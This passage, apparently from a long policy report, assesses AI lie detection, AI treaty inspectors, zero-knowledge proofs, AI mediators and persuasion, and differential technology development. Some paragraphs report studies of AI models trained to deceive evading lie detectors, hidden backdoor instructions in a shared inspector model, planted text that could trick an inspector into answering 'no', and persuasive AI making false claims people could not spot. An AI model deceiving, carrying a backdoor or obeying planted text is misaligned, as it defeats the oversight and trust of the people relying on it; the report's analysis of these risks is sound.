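People may act differently when offered a machine's verdict on whether someone is lying. Von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues (*Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, 2024) trained a language model on 1,536 true and false statements about weekend plans. The model was right 66.9% of the time, recognising 81% of the lies but 53% of the true statements.

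The researchers then asked 2,040 people to judge one statement each. They told everyone that half the statements were lies, paid a bonus for a correct judgment, and explained that an accusation could cost the writer money.

| Group of 510 people | Accused the writer of lying | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| No detector | 19% | 46% |
| Everyone saw the detector's verdict | 30% | 56% |
| Each person could buy the verdict for £0.05 | 32% | 51% |

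Without a lie detector's verdict, people accused far fewer writers than they knew to be lying. When everyone was shown the verdict, 40% accused the writer if the detector had labeled the statement a lie. Among people who had paid to see the verdict, 85% did. The buyers do not seem to have been more suspicious to begin with, because people in a fourth group who asked for the verdict but did not get it accused writers only slightly more often than the rest.

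This matters for institutions because investigators usually order a test intending to use the result. In the experiment, the software misclassified honest writers as liars 47% of the time, and a buyer would then probably have repeated the accusation. The study used small sums and strangers on the internet, so the size of the effect may differ in a police station, but the direction is worrying because weak detectors can do harm long before strong ones exist.

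### The case against strong lie detection soon, and the replies

A lie detector that could transform treaties or dictatorships would have to be much better than anything in these studies. It would be reasonable to say the capability has arrived when a detector catches at least 80% of liars and wrongly flags at most one honest person in 1,000, on people and topics it has never seen, even when the liars are unwilling and well trained. Applied to the 10,000 employees, it would catch eight spies and raise about ten false alarms.

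Sceptics point out that lying has no unique sign. Honest people also show fear, effort and hesitation, so better sensors may only measure an ambiguous signal more precisely. For this reason, the National Research Council expected further work on the polygraph to bring only modest improvements.

Optimists can reply that a detector needs no unique sign if it can combine many weak ones. Suppose each sign separates liars from honest people by an effect size d, the gap between the two groups' averages in standard deviations. If k such signs are independent, the accuracy of using them all is

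accuracy = Φ(d√k ÷ 2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A typical cue in text has an effect size of about 0.26, which gives 55% on its own. Twenty-five independent cues would give 74%, and 160 would give 95%.

Combining cues helps less when they overlap. A speaker who gives few details also gives few names, places and times, so the second and third cues add little to the first. Loconte and colleagues cite an estimate that combining known cues could reach about 68% accuracy. Their own higher average suggests that software has found some further signal, though part of it may come from flawed data. Even a test that was right about 95% of liars and 95% of honest people would wrongly flag about 500 of the 10,000 employees. The optimists' reply leaves the question open, but it doesn't show that the signal is strong enough.

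The next obstacle is a shortage of cases where people had a lot to lose and researchers have ground truth, meaning independent knowledge of who lied. Students who lie about a staged theft for a small payment may behave quite differently from a spy who faces prison. Real cases have the high stakes, but investigators often never learn who lied.

Governments could get more labelled examples by pooling their recordings of interrogations that later evidence resolved. Loconte and colleagues propose a large, shared, multilingual collection for training a general model of deception. The blogger's experiment also suggests that models already trained on other text need surprisingly few labelled lies. But resolved cases are a biased sample, because the liars in them are mostly ones who got caught. The best liars may be labelled "honest", which would train a model to classify similar people as honest.

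The last objection is that trained liars adapt. The National Research Council noted that people can deliberately alter every bodily signal a polygraph measures, and that serious spies have the strongest reasons to learn how. For text, *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) found that rewording statements could reduce a detector's accuracy to about chance.

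A lie detector may be harder to beat if it measures words, voice, face and pulse together, because a person would have to control them all at once. Attempts to beat it may also leave traces of their own, and an agency can keep its detector secret and change it often. These protections are plausible for a detector that one agency uses rarely, but less so for one that thousands of officers use, since a foreign intelligence service could obtain a copy or build something similar and train its people against it. A detector for verifying treaties could hardly stay secret, because both sides would have to trust it.

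Lie detection in AI models is a useful comparison because researchers can read a model's internal states and make it lie as often as they like. *Caught in the Act* (2025) found that simple classifiers using these states detected deception more accurately in larger models. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) tested four detectors on 31 open-weight models instructed to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. It also tested them on 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believed. The three detectors that used internal states or word probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 82% across lies and truths, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs showed in that reasoning. Training to deceive therefore defeated most of the detectors, even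 though the researchers could read the models' internal states and knew which answers were lies, advantages that no interrogator of people has.

### A worked estimate

The method of multiplying conditions shows how much each obstacle matters. Suppose a forecaster wants the probability that a detector meets the threshold by 2035 and gives these illustrative numbers:

- There is a 0.5 chance that people give off enough usable signs of lying, across different speakers and subjects.
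- If so, there is a 0.4 chance that developers obtain enough ground truth from high-stakes cases.
- If both hold, there is a 0.3 chance that the detector withstands trained liars.

P(strong lie detection) = 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06

The result is 6%. To find the condition that matters most, the forecaster can raise each number in turn and leave the others alone.

| Condition | Original number | Result if raised by 0.1 | Result if certain |
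|---|---|---|---|
| Enough usable signs | 0.5 | 7.2% | 12% |
| Enough ground truth | 0.4 | 7.5% | 15% |
| Withstands trained liars | 0.3 | 8.0% | 20% |

Resistance to trained liars affects the result most because it has the lowest starting estimate. The most informative evidence would be a demonstration that people with training, time and a large reward for success still can't fool the detector.

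The 6% estimate is only as reliable as the three numbers used to calculate it. More optimistic values of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would give 34%, while halving the original numbers would give less than 1%. The evidence seems closer to the original numbers than to the optimistic ones, mainly because accuracy falls on new subjects and nobody has shown that a detector can withstand determined opponents.

Weaker forms of lie detection are more likely. If the detector only has to meet the error rates on ordinary people, not trained liars, the same numbers imply a 20% chance. A tool that helps an investigator decide which of several statements to check first could be useful at 75% accuracy, and software may already be good enough for that on familiar subjects. Such a tool would be of little use to a treaty inspector facing a well-prepared official.

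## AI that could help make and keep agreements

Governments that want an agreement have to check what the other side does, because nobody can reliably tell whether a foreign official is lying. When the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests in 1963, Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and Washington wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, but every inspection was also a chance to spy. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that the treaty signed later that year did not ban underground tests, the kind that most needed inspectors.

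### Why rivals miss deals they would both prefer

Two rivals may both be better off if neither builds a certain weapon, but each would be worse off if it alone held back. If neither can see what the other is doing, both may build it.

Inspections can prove that a country is complying with an agreement, but they also expose secrets. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who think arms control is so rare because the access inspectors need can also show an enemy where to strike. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) lists some precautions that nuclear inspectors have accepted: escorts followed them everywhere, their hosts examined their equipment, and soft covers hid the shape of the warheads.

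Rivals also misjudge each other. A government may see a neighbour's air defences as preparation for an attack and attack first. Dafoe writes that AI governance must work out, among other things, how to reassure groups so that they do not act out of fear.

### When cheating pays

Suppose a country gains G by cheating, and suffers a penalty L if the other side catches it, which happens with probability p. Cheating pays when

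G > p × L

If a cheater gains 10 from a violation and the penalty for being caught is 50, inspectors must catch more than 20% of violations to make cheating unprofitable. This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain when caught. If it loses the gain as well, catching more than 17% is enough.

Repeated inspections can be useful even if each one is unlikely to find a violation. If each visit has an independent 5% chance of finding one, five visits have a 23% chance. Treaty designers can also write rules that raise the chance for each visit. The Alva Myrdal Centre (2026), a disarmament research centre at Uppsala University, scores 31 arms-control agreements on features such as how much inspectors may see, whether they are independent, and whether inspections happen automatically.

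If the gain from cheating is larger than the penalty, even the certainty of being caught will not deter a country. Daley points out that a country expecting a decisive and lasting lead in AI would have little reason to accept monitoring. A penalty may also fail to remove a country's advantage if it comes after the country has trained and copied a forbidden model.

False positives change the calculation because honest countries also get punished. If inspectors wrongly accuse an honest country with probability f, honesty costs f × L on average, and cheating pays when

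G > (p − f) × L

| Violations caught | Honest countries accused | Does cheating pay? (gain 10, penalty 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | No |
| 50% | 10% | No |
| 50% | 35% | Yes |

Frequent false alarms also make governments reluctant to punish anyone. Suppose inspectors make 1,000 checks, 50 of which involve real violations. A system that catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 10% of honest cases raises 45 correct alarms and 95 false ones. If the other side therefore punishes only one alarm in five, the average penalty per alarm falls from 50 to 10, making cheating worthwhile again.

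A second inspection can repair much of this damage. If it confirms 90% of the correct alarms and clears 95% of the false ones, about nine in ten of the remaining accusations are right. An AI system's alarm is therefore a good reason to inspect, but weak grounds for sanctions until an inspection confirms it. In an analysis of past treaties, the Alva Myrdal Centre similarly suggests monitoring computing continuously, with on-site inspections as a backstop.

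### How far the tools have come

| Tool | State of development in late 2026 | Weakest point |
|---|---|---|
| AI inspector with a fixed set of answers | Prototypes, on public data or small models | The inspected country supplies the data |
| Zero-knowledge proof | In use for small, exact calculations; far too slow for large AI models | It covers only the records somebody submits |
| AI mediator | Tested on thousands of British citizens | Negotiators have reasons to mislead it |
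| AI forecasts for officials | Available from ordinary models | Little evidence on secret intentions |
| AI inspector that rival states build together | Proposal | Each side must trust the result |

### AI inspectors that forget

A human inspector can't unread a rival's secret files, but operators can erase a computer's memory. In *Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (January 2025), Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues proposed using this difference. Both parties agree in advance on an AI model, the exact question, the data the model may see and the answers it may give. The model then runs on an isolated computer, answers only "yes" or "no", and keeps nothing. In one of their examples, a regulator learns whether a company stores customers' data insecurely, but nothing else about its systems.

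*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests a similar arrangement for a treaty limiting AI research. A model would screen a laboratory's code, experiment logs and documents, and might report only findings relevant to compliance.

Existing hardware can do part of this. A secure enclave is a protected area of a computer that the computer's owner can't read or alter, and it issues a signed certificate showing which program ran. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes a trial in which OpenMined, AISI and Anthropic used an enclave to test a model with biology questions. The enclave certified that it had run only the code both sides approved, and the test took less than two hours. The trial showed that the procedure works, but the model (the old GPT-2) and the questions were public, so nobody had a reason to attack the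 enclave.

Duddu and He (2026), in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, gave three small models documents containing sensitive details and asked questions designed to extract them. Without special protection, the models disclosed such details in 49% to 100% of their answers. Training the models to resist and having another model check each answer reduced this to 4% or less. The test may have missed some indirect leaks, because the same type of model both guarded the answers and judged whether they contained such leaks. The parties also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and Duddu and He left out attacks that infer secrets from a chip's physical behaviour.

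Answers in free text are especially risky. In *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), researchers gave models a secret word and had them write stories. When told not to reveal the word "lighthouse", Claude Opus 4.6 wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens. A guesser choosing between two possible secrets picked the right one from this model's stories 78% of the time. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that eight models refused all 160 direct requests for a secret number but still leaked it indirectly. A model's refusal to reveal a secret when asked is therefore weak evidence that it can keep one.

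A yes-or-no answer reveals much less, but a series of them can reveal a lot. Twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish about a million possibilities, enough to find one hidden base on a map of a million squares. The parties therefore have to agree on the number of questions as well as their wording.

The biggest weakness of an AI inspector is that the inspected country supplies its data. The country could run a forbidden project on another computer, or hide text in its files that tricks the model into answering "no". *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* raises both problems. It says outsiders must be able to confirm that the right review takes place every time, and the reviewing model must resist manipulation. The inspector would therefore need support from physical inspections, chip inventories and satellite monitoring.

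### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof convinces somebody that a claim is true without revealing anything more. Suppose Anna says she has coloured a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. Ben wants proof, but Anna wants to keep her colouring secret.

Anna swaps the three colours at random and covers every country. Ben picks a border, and she uncovers the countries on either side. He sees two different colours but learns nothing about the rest of the map, because she swaps the colours again before each round. If the map has 20 borders and at least one has matching colours on both sides, Ben has at least a 5% chance per round of finding one. After 100 rounds, a false claim has less than a 1% chance of going undetected.

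Computers can apply the same idea to other calculations. In principle, a laboratory could prove that a training run stayed below a treaty limit without showing anyone its code.

Nuclear inspectors have used physical measurements for a similar purpose. The Soviet SS-20 and SS-25 missiles looked identical from outside, but the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned only the SS-20. Inspectors could tell them apart with a device that measured neutrons, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). The paper adds that no comparable test could detect harmful AI behaviour in advance.

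Speed is the first limit on using cryptography with AI. Duddu and He cite a method that hides the data but takes about five minutes to produce each token with a 7-billion-parameter model. At that speed, a 100-token answer would take more than eight hours. An enclave usually slows a model by less than 7%, so most prototypes use enclaves despite their weaker guarantees.

Many claims also depend on something outside the computer. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) gives the example of an employer who needs to know whether a worker is fit to work at heights, without seeing the worker's medical file. That still requires a doctor's judgement. Similarly, a perfect proof about one data centre's records can't show that a country has no other data centre.

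Enclaves are hard to use between rivals, who do not trust each other's chips. *If you can't trust then verify* notes that in decades of arms-control talks, America and Russia never agreed on a chip design that both could trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to collect raw evidence of what a group of AI computers has done without a chip that both sides trust. Inspectors would still have to work out from that evidence whether the computers had been used within the rules.

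### AI mediators

The best-known experiment on AI mediation is the "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to write statements that a divided group could endorse. Each member first gave an opinion on a social or political issue. The model then drafted a group statement and revised it after the members criticised it. The researchers used people's ratings from earlier rounds to train the model to maximise the group's approval.

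Harvard Chan School's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics* reports on experiments involving 5,734 people, in which participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Participants found the AI's statements clearer and better at presenting the majority's view, but the two kinds of statement did not differ significantly in how well they included the minority's view. Disagreement fell in groups that used the AI mediator but not in groups that talked without one. The results were similar in a citizens' assembly chosen to reflect the national population.

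A 56% preference is modest, but the mediator is fast, cheap to run and could serve thousands of groups at once. It is much less clear that the mediator would help governments. The participants could say what they thought and lost nothing by compromising, whereas diplomats have to follow instructions, keep secrets and satisfy a minister.

A diplomat has reasons to mislead a mediator, for example by claiming that her country needs 500 missiles when it would settle for 300. The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when a buyer and a seller each hide what they would accept, no mediator can in general guarantee every deal that would benefit both without an outside subsidy. This limit would apply even to a more capable AI mediator, but such a system could still find more of the possible deals, especially in talks with so many issues that human negotiators overlook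 useful trades.

Diplomats have begun to try simpler tools. Climate talks can have more than 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of documents, which is a lot for a small delegation to handle. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) describes a July 2025 session where negotiators from nine African countries used AI to set priorities and find shared positions. These countries were broadly on the same side, which makes the task easier than mediation between enemies. Digital Watch's *How AI Is Transforming Diplomacy and Conflict Management* reports that Harvard's Belfer Center has also started a project called MOVE 37 to build prototypes for diplomacy.

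### Forecasts for officials

Governments might misjudge each other less if they had better forecasts. An official could ask a model how likely a rival is to mobilise its army within 30 days, then ask how likely that would be if her own government moved troops to the border. If the second estimate is much higher, the planned deployment may provoke the attack it is meant to deter.

AI systems are already useful forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute tests them on a benchmark called ForecastBench, using a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty, on which lower is better. In October 2025 the best language model scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081. The institute projected that models would match superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved greatly since then, so the best ones may now be close to superforecasters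 or ahead of them.

A model's average score over many questions may be a poor guide to its accuracy on the ones that matter most to a foreign ministry. Wars between great powers are rare, so there are few past cases to test a model on, and the decisive evidence may be a conversation between two generals. It is also impossible to check both of the official's forecasts, because her government will either move the troops or keep them at home. Forecasts are probably most useful for frequent events with clear outcomes, such as votes, sanctions and missile tests. A good record on those would give officials some reason to take a model's forecast seriously when it differs from their own view of a rarer event.

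### Can rivals trust the same model?

Two sides that use an AI inspector or mediator have to trust the AI instead of each other. If an American company built the model, China might suspect that it contained a hidden instruction to overlook American violations. China could not rule this out by examining the model's parameters, because nobody can yet reliably find such instructions in them.

One reply is that the rivals could build the model together. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests an "Evaluations Bot", an AI system that countries would design jointly and use to test each other's models. It would replace human inspectors, who might leak secrets. The bot is only a proposal. The paper's feasibility estimates assume political will like that in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and even under that assumption the paper has little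 confidence in them.

Rivals could also test the system together before they agree on a treaty. Daley cites the precedent of the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test ban's monitoring system. An AI model might be obsolete long before such a process finished, so Daley recommends short testing cycles. The tests would have to use cases that both sides can see. In 2025 Chinese researchers published an AI system that distinguishes real nuclear warheads from decoys (The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector*), but training and testing it required sensitive nuclear data that a foreign government would normally not be allowed to examine.

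A third possibility is to use several models from different countries. Suppose each of three models misses 10% of violations and wrongly flags 5% of honest cases. If their mistakes are independent and a case is flagged only when at least two models flag it, together they miss 2.8% of violations and wrongly flag 0.7% of honest cases. But models trained on similar text make similar mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller. If America and China each supply one model and the two disagree, the third model decides the case, so it matters who built it.

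As with a shared lie detector, a cheat could practise against any model that both sides can examine. The parties could choose at random from a large set of approved models on the day of the inspection, so a cheat would have to fool all of them.

Even a trustworthy model might not settle the political argument. Daley describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a country to restrict access, the restrictions leave doubt, and opponents of the treaty use that doubt to demand more access. Better AI can make this worse, because a rival may use it to extract unexpected secrets from data that looks harmless. An inspector that can give only a fixed set of answers would help, since the inspected country could see exactly what information left the site.

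### The same skill used to persuade

An AI mediator that understands what each person cares about might also be good at changing their minds. The best evidence is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), first published in June. In the main experiments, people in Britain rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders could win up to £1,000, and the debaters among them included four world champions.

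| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI system and seen what it would have written in their place. They still lost.

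In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, the AI system increased the average donation by 21 pence, and canvassers from a firm that used to fundraise for the charity increased it by about 7 pence.

The AI systems seem to have won mainly by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants could hardly tell when their partner gave them false information. When the researchers limited an AI system to messages of human length and speed, it made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters.

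After a median of ten months, the AI systems' effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and their effect on donations was undetectable after about four and a half months. This fading would matter less in a negotiation, because a negotiator needs to stay persuaded only until she signs. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, and a foreign minister with her own experts would probably be harder to persuade.

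These results make a mediator's approval ratings harder to interpret. If both sides like a draft, the mediator may have found common ground, or it may have persuaded one side to accept a bad deal. An adviser that an official consults every day has more opportunity to influence her, because it can persuade her again before the effect fades. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build such systems could gain power, since they can decide which positions their models are made to support.

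The experiment with limited messages suggests a practical safeguard. Negotiators could restrict a mediator to short written proposals, require it to send both sides the same text, and have their own staff check its factual claims before anyone replies. These limits would slow the mediator somewhat but remove much of what made the AI systems so persuasive.

Secret agreements create a different danger, because the parties may be conspiring against everyone else. Two companies could use a confidential AI inspector to check that neither had broken a price-fixing deal, and plotters could use one to test each other's commitment to a coup. Such groups often fail today because their members can't trust one another. Publicly registering the questions an inspector may answer would make this harder, though it would not stop people who run an open-weight model on their own computers.

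## Whether one capability can be moved apart from the rest

A government might want AI that can check compliance with treaties but fear AI that can black out its cities. Whether it can get the first sooner while delaying the second depends on how much the two abilities have in common.

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom used the term differential technological development for slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the dangers of other technologies. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) builds on this idea and advises funders and regulators to consider how technologies affect one another and change their relative timing to reduce a particular risk.

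Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* gives examples of three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology changes the dangerous thing itself, as code locks do when they make a stolen nuclear weapon harder to use. A defensive technology reduces the harm without changing the danger, as seat belts do. A substitute provides the same benefit with less risk, as solar power does when it replaces coal. Researchers are already racing to install one protective technology, encryption that can withstand quantum computers, because those computers may one day break nearly all current encryption.

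The argument for the strategy has five premises:

- The order in which technologies arrive affects how much harm they do.
- People can change that order.
- Developers can move one capability without moving the others just as far.
- People can tell protective capabilities from dangerous ones in advance.
- Enough companies and governments will go along.

For AI, the premise about moving one capability separately is the most doubtful.

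### Why order matters

Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas. Technologies that arrive early also attract investment, set standards and shape the laws that later technologies have to follow.

Changing the order in which capabilities arrive can reduce harm rather than only postpone it, even if attackers and defenders both get the new tools in the end. Suppose an AI intruder causes $1 billion of damage a month and arrives a year before the defence that stops it. Halving that gap prevents $6 billion of damage. Some harms that could happen in the meantime, such as a nuclear war, are also irreversible.

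Rapid progress makes short gaps more important. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an attacker whose model is six months newer than the defender's can automate tasks about three times as long.

The sceptic is right that bringing a protective tool forward achieves nothing if it won't work when it arrives. For example, a patch-writing program that arrives a year early does little for a pumping station whose owner never installs the patches.

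### Do technologies arrive when they are due?

Technological determinism is the view that technologies arrive when they are due, whatever anyone wants. Bostrom's "technology completion conjecture", a long-run version of this view, is that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide.

Sandberg takes the conjecture seriously because it is so hard to stop everyone from developing a technology. But the conjecture gives no dates. Charles Babbage thought of a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991, although workshops in Babbage's time could probably have made the parts. Sandberg calls such inventions "sleeping beauties" because they can go unbuilt for a long time until someone invests the money or effort. *Differential technological development*,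 an introduction to the subject, quotes Bostrom's later argument that a technology's effects also depend on who develops it, when and in what context, and that funders can influence all of these.

Public attitudes can also change when a technology arrives. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, suggests that opponents of nuclear power stopped or greatly delayed certain types of nuclear technology without a direct ban, by making them too expensive to develop. Whether or not this was good for humanity, it is evidence that commercially promising technologies don't always arrive on schedule.

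Technological determinism seems nearly right for AI capabilities that many companies want. OpenAI caught up with Anthropic's Mythos Preview so quickly that the world would probably have had a similar model by the summer even if Anthropic had never built it. Determinism is much less convincing for an AI treaty inspector, which has few customers and could easily be neglected for years after it becomes possible.

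A technology can also take different forms. The same ability to read files could be built into an inspector that answers only "yes" or "no", or into one that sends a rival's files back to whoever deployed it.

### By-products and special inputs

Some abilities are by-products of general skill in coding, reading and reasoning. Others also need things that a better general model does not supply, such as satellites, labelled examples or ground truth.

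A formula that Dafoe uses for inputs that depend on one another makes the difference exact:

capability = min(general skill, special data, equipment)

Each input to a capability gets a score for the level of performance it would allow, and the lowest score sets the capability's level. Suppose general skill is at 6. Finding software flaws is also at 6, because there is plenty of software to practise on. Lie detection is only at 2, because reliable data on who is lying is scarce and scores 2. If general skill rises to 8, flaw-finding rises with it, but lie detection stays at 2. The formula is too strict, because a clever model can partly make up for poor data, but it shows why one advance can greatly improve some abilities and leave others almost unchanged.

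Mythos Preview is good evidence that cyber-offence is largely a by-product of general progress in AI models. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for its cyber abilities, which followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

The evidence on the other capabilities suggests the following places on the scale.

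| Capability | What limits it most | Type | What could change its timing separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting flaws | General coding skill | By-product | Very little, apart from access to the best models |
| Staying hidden in a network | Probably practice against active defenders | Mixed | Realistic ranges, records of real intrusions |
| Reading messages and identifying writers | General reading skill | By-product | Access to messages and writing samples |
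| Face recognition in the street | Cameras and picture quality | Special inputs | Cameras, identity databases |
| Tracking missile launchers | Frequent images | Special inputs | Satellites, drones |
| Lie detection | Ground truth from serious cases | Special inputs | Recordings with known outcomes |
| Mediation | General language skill, honest information from the parties | Mostly by-product | Trial negotiations, ratings of drafts |
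| Treaty inspection | Computers and data that both sides trust | Special inputs | Secure hardware, joint tests |

A capability that emerges as a by-product of training for something else is hard to slow on its own. For example, a company that removed all the training material useful for finding software flaws would have to remove much of what teaches a model to program, and programming is one of the main things its customers pay for. The company can instead slow development of the whole model, restrict who uses it, or try to suppress the one skill during training.

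In April 2026, Anthropic experimented with efforts to "differentially reduce" the cyber capabilities of its new model, Opus 4.7, according to the company's announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*. The model still made large gains elsewhere. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* reports that its accuracy on a test of reasoning about documents rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. But its cyber ability was similar to that of its predecessor, Opus 4.6, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's documentation.

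This is the most direct evidence that a developer can hold back one by-product while others improve. It is weak evidence of how much the suppression contributed, because measuring that would require comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without it. The effort also covered only one company's model and did not constrain competitors.

Capabilities that depend on special inputs are easier to control because someone can supply or withhold those inputs. An intelligence agency that keeps its interrogation archive private may delay everyone else's lie detectors without affecting translation or medical software. Satellites are particularly easy to control because they need large, expensive and visible infrastructure. Sandberg finds that bans tend to work on technologies that need such infrastructure and to fail on those that people can develop cheaply out of sight.

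Restricting an input can hold back a capability only if the input is scarce. Nobody can hold back facial recognition by withholding photographs of faces, because they are all over the internet, but a city can still decide how many cameras to install.

Withholding an input can also lead to a sudden advance later. Suppose that, in the formula, general skill rises to 10 while ground truth stays at 2. If an agency then releases a large archive that raises ground truth to 9, lie detection jumps from 2 to 9 with little warning. Dafoe calls such unused capacity an overhang. A government that delays a capability this way should use the time to prepare for a jump.

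General models may create some of the missing inputs themselves. Dafoe suggested in 2018 that machines that understood language could make it cheap to build enormous datasets from the internet. For instance, a model might search millions of court records for statements that later evidence disproved. Lie detection would then be more of a by-product of progress in general models, although the dataset would still consist mostly of lies that had been detected.

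### Arriving together or one at a time

Dafoe put the speed and breadth of progress at the start of his technical agenda for a practical reason. If most powerful capabilities arrive at the same moment, research on their order is largely wasted. He lists several ways in which this could happen:

- **A shared core ability.** Many tasks may depend on one skill. Deep learning, for example, brought rapid progress in image recognition, translation, speech recognition and games.
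- **A removed bottleneck.** Several inputs may be ready while one is missing. Powered flight had to wait for a good enough engine. In AI, a single large training set has sometimes produced a sudden jump.
- **AI that speeds up AI research.** Each generation of systems helps to build the next, so progress feeds on itself.

A surge of investment could have a similar effect. Cheap copying could too, since the computers used to train a system can then run thousands of copies of it.

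Technology has usually advanced gradually, unevenly and in many places at once. Dafoe cites writers such as Robin Hanson and Katja Grace, who doubted for that reason that AI would be different.

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the idea that skills in working with code and text share a common core. Mythos Preview solved every challenge it attempted on Cybench, a set of hacking problems, on the first try. It also scored 94.6% on graduate-level science questions and beat Opus 4.6 by 16.6 percentage points on a system administration test. According to AISI, the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks.

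AI has also begun to speed up its own development, according to METR's estimate for Anthropic. This should make the by-products arrive closer together. It does much less for the other abilities in the short run, because they need things that faster research on language models doesn't supply, such as satellites or data on which witnesses lied.

Progress outside the shared core has stayed uneven. Results in lie detection are weak, and even within hacking, the ability to evade detection has lagged behind the other skills.

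It is therefore better to assume that finding flaws, reading messages, persuasion and mediation will arrive together, and that lie detection and tracking missile launchers will arrive separately. A government waiting for a persuasive AI mediator should expect skilled AI propagandists at about the same time, but it can't assume that a reliable lie detector will come with them.

### Is a flaw-finding tool protective or dangerous?

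It is hard to sort capabilities into protective and dangerous ones. Nielsen points out that a missile shield looks defensive, but a country that no longer fears retaliation may be more willing to strike first. Bostrom's 2002 paper listed surveillance among the technologies that reduce risk, whereas Nielsen expects it to increase risk by default. He observes that thoughtful people often disagree about which label is right, even though each finds the answer obvious.

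Experts can also miss a danger. In the 1960s the Soviet scientist Pyotr Ufimtsev studied surfaces that don't reflect radar. Military censors saw no reason to keep the work secret, and American engineers later used it to develop a stealth bomber.

Sandberg replies that some predictions are much easier than others. Physicists could tell that nuclear weapons would be more destructive than ordinary bombs before anyone had built one, because nuclear reactions release far more energy. Prediction is also easier when a technology improves gradually, because people can study the weaker versions first. Companies have done this with AI flaw-finding by testing several generations of it. It is still a difficult case because it has both large benefits and large harms.

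Anthropic's categories reflect this. According to *Section 3*, a summary of the cyber part of the company's report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic classes finding flaws as "dual use" and developing exploits as "high risk dual use". For future models on general release, it planned to block most requests in the high-risk category. This is a sensible place to draw a line, but it hinders defenders, who often need a working exploit to check whether a flaw is serious and whether a repair has fixed it.

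The order of access matters more than the label. Suppose defenders get a flaw-finding tool before attackers do, and it finds a serious flaw on every machine in a country. The owners of 70% of the machines install updates, and each month 30% of the remaining vulnerable machines in that group get repaired. The other 30% of machines never do. If H is the head start in months, the share still vulnerable when attackers get the tool is

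0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7^H

| Defenders' head start | Machines still vulnerable |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 3 months | 54% |
| 6 months | 38% |
| 12 months | 31% |

The first three months of a head start protect nearly half the machines, while months seven to twelve protect only another 7%. Leading open-weight models currently trail closed models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. A head start of that length would leave between 36% and 47% of the machines exposed, provided no attacker gained access to a closed model sooner.

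In this example, the tool protects owners who install updates and endangers the rest. *The dual-use gap* raises the same worry about OpenAI's plans for AI-assisted cyber defence, which may not reach everyone who needs it. Better defences for a few large companies could also lead criminals to target hospitals and small firms instead.

A technology that protects against one threat can make a different conflict worse. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance pt 1* describes a hypothetical country that builds impenetrable walls to keep out one neighbour's army. A second neighbour has biological weapons but has never used them, for fear that the disease would spread back across the border, and the walls remove that fear. Advice to build the walls because they are "defensive" would have been disastrous, so the label has to specify who is defending against whom. Nielsen more modestly recommends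 having independent people regularly re-examine each judgement.

### How many actors have to go along?

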